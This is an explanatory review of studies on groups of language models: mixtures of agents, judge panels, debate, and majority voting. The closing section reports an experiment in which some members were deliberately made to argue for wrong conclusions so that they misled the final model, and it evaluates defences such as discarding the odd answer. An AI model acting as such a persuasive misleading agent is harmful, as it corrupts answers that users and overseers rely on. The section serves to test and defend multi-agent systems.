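A mixture of agents passes on much more text, and its final model can write an answer that no earlier model gave. Wang and colleagues measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the system's answers to those of a fixed competitor. Their three-layer mixture of open models scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. A two-layer version scored 61.3% with six different models in the first layer and 56.7% with six samples from one model. These preference scores do not show how often the answers were correct.

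A drawback of variety is that adding different models often means adding weaker ones. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that more variety helps when the models' average quality stays the same, but that repeated samples from the best model often beat a mixture of different models.

### Judges facing conflicting evidence

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied panels that check claims against evidence. For some of the claims, the correct verdict is that the evidence conflicts. One of these was that face masks cause hypoxia. Some of the evidence refuted this for healthy people, and some qualified the refutation for lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

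In the first test, the judges could choose only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". On 150 claims with conflicting evidence from the AVeriTeC collection, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone gave a one-sided verdict 84.0% of the time. A majority vote among Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini did so 88.7% of the time. The high rates are unsurprising because the judges had no way to report a conflict. The increase may come partly from the two added judges being more one-sided than Haiku, rather than from voting itself. A second, artificially constructed set of claims did not show the same increase.

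Xu then added "conflicting" as a fourth option, with detailed instructions and three worked examples of when to use it. The panel still gave one-sided verdicts on 28 of the 150 claims. All three votes were available for 27 of these:

- On 14 claims, the judges unanimously gave the same one-sided verdict.
- On 13 claims, two judges outvoted a third who had flagged the conflict.

In the unanimous cases, all the judges shared the error, so no method of counting their votes could have corrected it. The other 13 cases included dissenting votes, but the majority rule discarded them, as happened to the lone dissenting source in the mixed groups of the three-source example.

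A simple remedy for suppressed dissent is to withhold a one-sided verdict whenever any judge answers "conflicting". This reduced the one-sided verdicts from 28 to 15, which is consistent with the rule catching all 13 cases where judges who answered "conflicting" were outvoted and none of the unanimous errors. But accuracy on 100 claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%.

That trade looks roughly even in Xu's sample, where the rule avoided 13 errors and lost 11 correct verdicts. But conflicting evidence is much rarer in AVeriTeC as a whole. Its development set has 38 claims with conflicting evidence and 427 with one-sided evidence. At the same rates, the rule would avoid about three errors there and lose about 47 correct verdicts. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if a false one-sided verdict does far more harm than a needless verdict of "conflicting", or if a person can review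 the flagged claims.

Some warnings about conflicting evidence are lost in a single judge's verdict, before the panel votes. Xu took claims on which GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had each wrongly given a one-sided verdict, and asked the same model in a new conversation whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. The models answered yes for 66% and 62% of these claims, and quoted evidence for each side. They answered yes for only 8% and 12% of the claims on which their one-sided verdicts had been right. A second query per claim could therefore recover many warnings that even a unanimous panel would omit. But the question draws attention to conflict, so the test cannot show whether the models had detected it when they gave their verdicts. The test also relies on AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has independently checked how reliable its "conflicting" label is.

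### Debate among copies of one model

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate among five copies of a small model with a vote on the copies' first answers. They used seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
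| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from having several answers to vote on. On arithmetic, debate made the Qwen models much less accurate. A single copy was right 81% of the time and a vote without debate 99%, but a vote after five rounds of debate was right only 67%.

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues use a version of the urn model that produced correlated votes in the beta-binomial jury. Each model has a number of points for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its points. After reading the group's answers, it adds one point to an answer for each model that gave it. Suppose a model has seven points for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. If it reads five answers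 from models like itself, an average of 3.5 will be right. Its expected total for the right answer becomes 10.5 points out of 15, which is still 70%.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, debate doesn't change the average member's accuracy, but it makes the members' answers more alike, so a vote after the debate is equivalent to fewer independent votes than one before it.

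The theorem applies to debates in which models count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so it cannot represent a model that changes its mind because it has read a valid proof. Choi and colleagues also tried making members keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's accuracy after debate to about 75% or 76%, still slightly below the accuracy of a vote with no debate.

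### Discussion among different models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, got a more favourable result with three small models from different developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The models estimated the number of disks in photographs of a jar, then discussed their estimates in short messages until they agreed.

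The average of the three models' first estimates had a squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.164 for the estimate they agreed on after discussion. The typical error therefore fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Discussion also did better than only showing the models one another's estimates. When the groups consisted of three copies of one model, discussion brought no reliable gain over averaging, as the martingale theorem would predict.

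The same three models also forecast 44 results in the 2026 football World Cup. The forecasts they agreed on in discussion were more accurate than the average of their independent forecasts in 31 cases. The agreed forecasts were about as accurate as prices on the betting market Polymarket, although the models had no access to recent news.

Gemini alone beat the mixed group in both experiments. The gains may therefore have come from discussion giving more weight to the strongest member, which cannot happen among identical copies. This would still be useful, because the strongest model differed in other tasks and the researchers could not have identified it in advance.

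Using different models does not guarantee that discussion will improve accuracy. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), different models discussed how prediction-market questions had turned out. Discussion changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones. GPT-4o, whose errors were least correlated with the others', lost 26 right answers and gained 16. DeepSeek and Llama come from different developers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.69. GPT-4o may therefore have changed its answers to match a majority whose members tended to make the same mistakes.

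### People and models as judges of a debate

In another form of debate, two models argue for assigned sides and a judge decides who is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments. The judges chose between two statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

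People's accuracy improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. The results for models were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because people began below the 50% expected from guessing, while these models began near 85%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. With those instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both improved clearly.

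Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. The accuracy of votes among people rose from 43.1% before reading the debate to 62.5% afterwards, and letting people discuss the debate brought no further gain. Among models, discussion raised the average judge's accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in a panel of seven judges drawn from five different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

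The behaviour of outvoted judges helps explain the difference. In the seven-judge panels of copies, 16.5% of judges in a correct minority gave up their answer, compared with 8.6% of those in a wrong minority. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers had planted the judges' initial beliefs, so these rates may not apply to beliefs that models form themselves.

### Reconciling the debate studies

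Suppose a share a of a group's members are right before a discussion. Let c be the share of wrong members who then correct themselves, and s the share of right members who switch to a wrong answer. The average accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − as

If half of the members start out right, discussion helps whenever wrong members are more likely to switch than right ones. If 80% start out right, wrong members must be more than four times as likely to switch. Discussion can therefore more easily help people who start out 41% right than models that start out 85% right.

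Variety can raise c to the extent that the models' errors differ, while copies have little new to tell one another.

The studies also measure different things. An average of estimates can leave more room for improvement than a majority vote on right-or-wrong answers. Raising the judges' average accuracy may also leave the panel's verdict unchanged. If two judges are right and one is wrong, persuading the third raises average accuracy from 67% to 100%, but the majority was already right. The panel only appears more certain. Keeping the judges' first answers takes little effort and preserves a record of their original disagreement.

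A system that combines confidence scores after a debate also needs to account for what the models learned from one another. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested 30 pairs of models on five tasks. Adding the log-odds of two models that agreed gave overconfident results, so the researchers multiplied the sum by a discount, w, learned from questions with known answers. If both models are 80% confident, a w of 0.5 lowers their combined confidence from 94% to 80%. The discount made the confidence scores considerably more accurate without changing any answers, but like any fixed correction, it cannot identify the questions on which both models make the same mistake.

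### Predicting a group's tipping point

When many models repeatedly read one another's answers, the group can settle on the truth or on an error, depending on how many members start with the right answer. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) tried to predict the outcome from measurements on a single model.

Suppose a share x of a large group is right about a true-or-false claim, and each member reads a representative sample of the others' messages. In a simplified version of Fukushima's model, the share that is right in the next round is

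1 / (1 + e^−[h + b(2x − 1)])

Here h is a member's leaning towards the right answer before it reads any messages, and b is how strongly the messages influence it. If h is 0.3 and b is 3, the tipping point is about 34%. A group that starts with 30% of its members right falls to about 12%, while one that starts at 40% rises to about 95%. With b still at 3, the tipping point moves to 66% if h is −0.3. If h is above about 0.42, there is no tipping point, and the group moves towards the right answer from any start.

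Fukushima estimated these influences from 31,824 separate queries to Llama 3.1 8B. In the fitted model, each message also has less influence when a copy reads more of them. The model predicted that groups of 32 copies would always move towards the truth if each copy read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average.

Fukushima had registered this prediction in advance, and it failed. In 1,414 runs, the right answer won less than half of the time from every starting point, and only 28% to 45% of the time even when three quarters of the copies began with it. The main cause was h, which depends on how a claim is worded. It averaged 0.94 for the claims used in the measurements but only 0.16 to 0.55 for those in the group experiment. With the correct value of h for each claim, the same model reproduced the results fairly well.

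Groups of Llama copies tended to affirm whatever claim they discussed. They affirmed four false claims, but when Fukushima negated those claims, the groups affirmed the negated versions too, and nearly all of them were right. Their near-unanimity after eight rounds therefore mostly reflected how the question was phrased. Asking a group about both a claim and its negation would expose this bias.

The method worked much better with a second model, Qwen3 8B, when Fukushima measured h separately for each claim. It correctly predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions, and its predicted tipping points were off by four percentage points on average. Single-model measurements can therefore be enough to predict a group's behaviour, but only if they use the exact claims the group will discuss.

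### When to overturn a majority

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that final answers alone cannot show when a panel's majority is wrong, for any rule that treats all members and all answers alike. If three members say A and two say B, the three might be right, or they might be wrong because they share a fault. The votes are the same in both cases, so a rule that reliably sides with the majority in the first case must also do so in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires further information, such as the members' reasoning.

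He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, used the course of a debate as that information. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and ended split 2 to 1 on 686 of them. The dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%), so always siding with the dissenter would have given the wrong answer on about three-quarters of the split questions.

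The researchers trained a small classifier, not a language model, to recognise the exceptions. It used 22 features, such as how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning and which models had changed position. It replaced a wrong majority answer with a right one 39 times and a right one with a wrong one 9 times, which raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76.0%. Having GPT-4o read the debates and choose a side lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. GPT-4o corrected 70 wrong majority answers, more than the classifier did, but overturned 94 right ones.

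The 1.7-point gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the classifier's threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. The method also needs questions with known answers, a full debate on every question, and GPT-4o to supply eight of the features.

The totals in He and colleagues' paper also suggest that agreement after a debate can be almost useless as a sign of accuracy. On WinoGrande, one of their question sets, which has two possible answers per question, the majority was right on 129 of the 150 split votes (86%). The majority's overall accuracy of 84.6% on 332 questions implies that unanimous answers were right only about 84% of the time. Debate may have turned many split votes into unanimous ones without making the answers more accurate.

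The rate at which all the models are wrong limits these methods too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that, on one set of multi-step reasoning questions, none of three models had given the right answer in 83.1% of the cases where the majority was wrong.

### A faulty member in a mixture of agents

The model that disagrees may also be the faulty one. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested mixtures of models arranged in two layers of three, with a final model that wrote the answer. They made one or more members argue for wrong conclusions. In the worst cases, a single faulty member erased nearly all the benefit of the mixture. A majority vote would have outvoted one wrong answer out of three, but a model that reads full answers can give more weight to one persuasive answer than to two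 others.

A larger final model resisted the faulty members better on a reading test but not on general questions. Three faulty members did more damage in the first layer than in the second. In the second layer, they could read correct answers from the first and became less misleading. When the researchers hid those answers from them, they did more damage the closer they were to the final model.

Wolf and colleagues tested several defences. One runs the final model on every subset of the three answers and takes a vote. This requires seven runs instead of one and recovered only part of the loss. Another sorts the three answers into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. It needs little extra computation and recovered most of the loss.

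Discarding the odd answer worked because only one member was faulty. On the reading test, the researchers had given the other members the correct answer, so the odd answer was always wrong. If two members shared a mistake, the same filter would delete the only correct answer before it reached the final model, much as the majority vote discarded the lone warnings in Xu's panels. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping all three answers and telling the final model how they were grouped, but this recovered much less of the lost accuracy than deleting the odd answer did.
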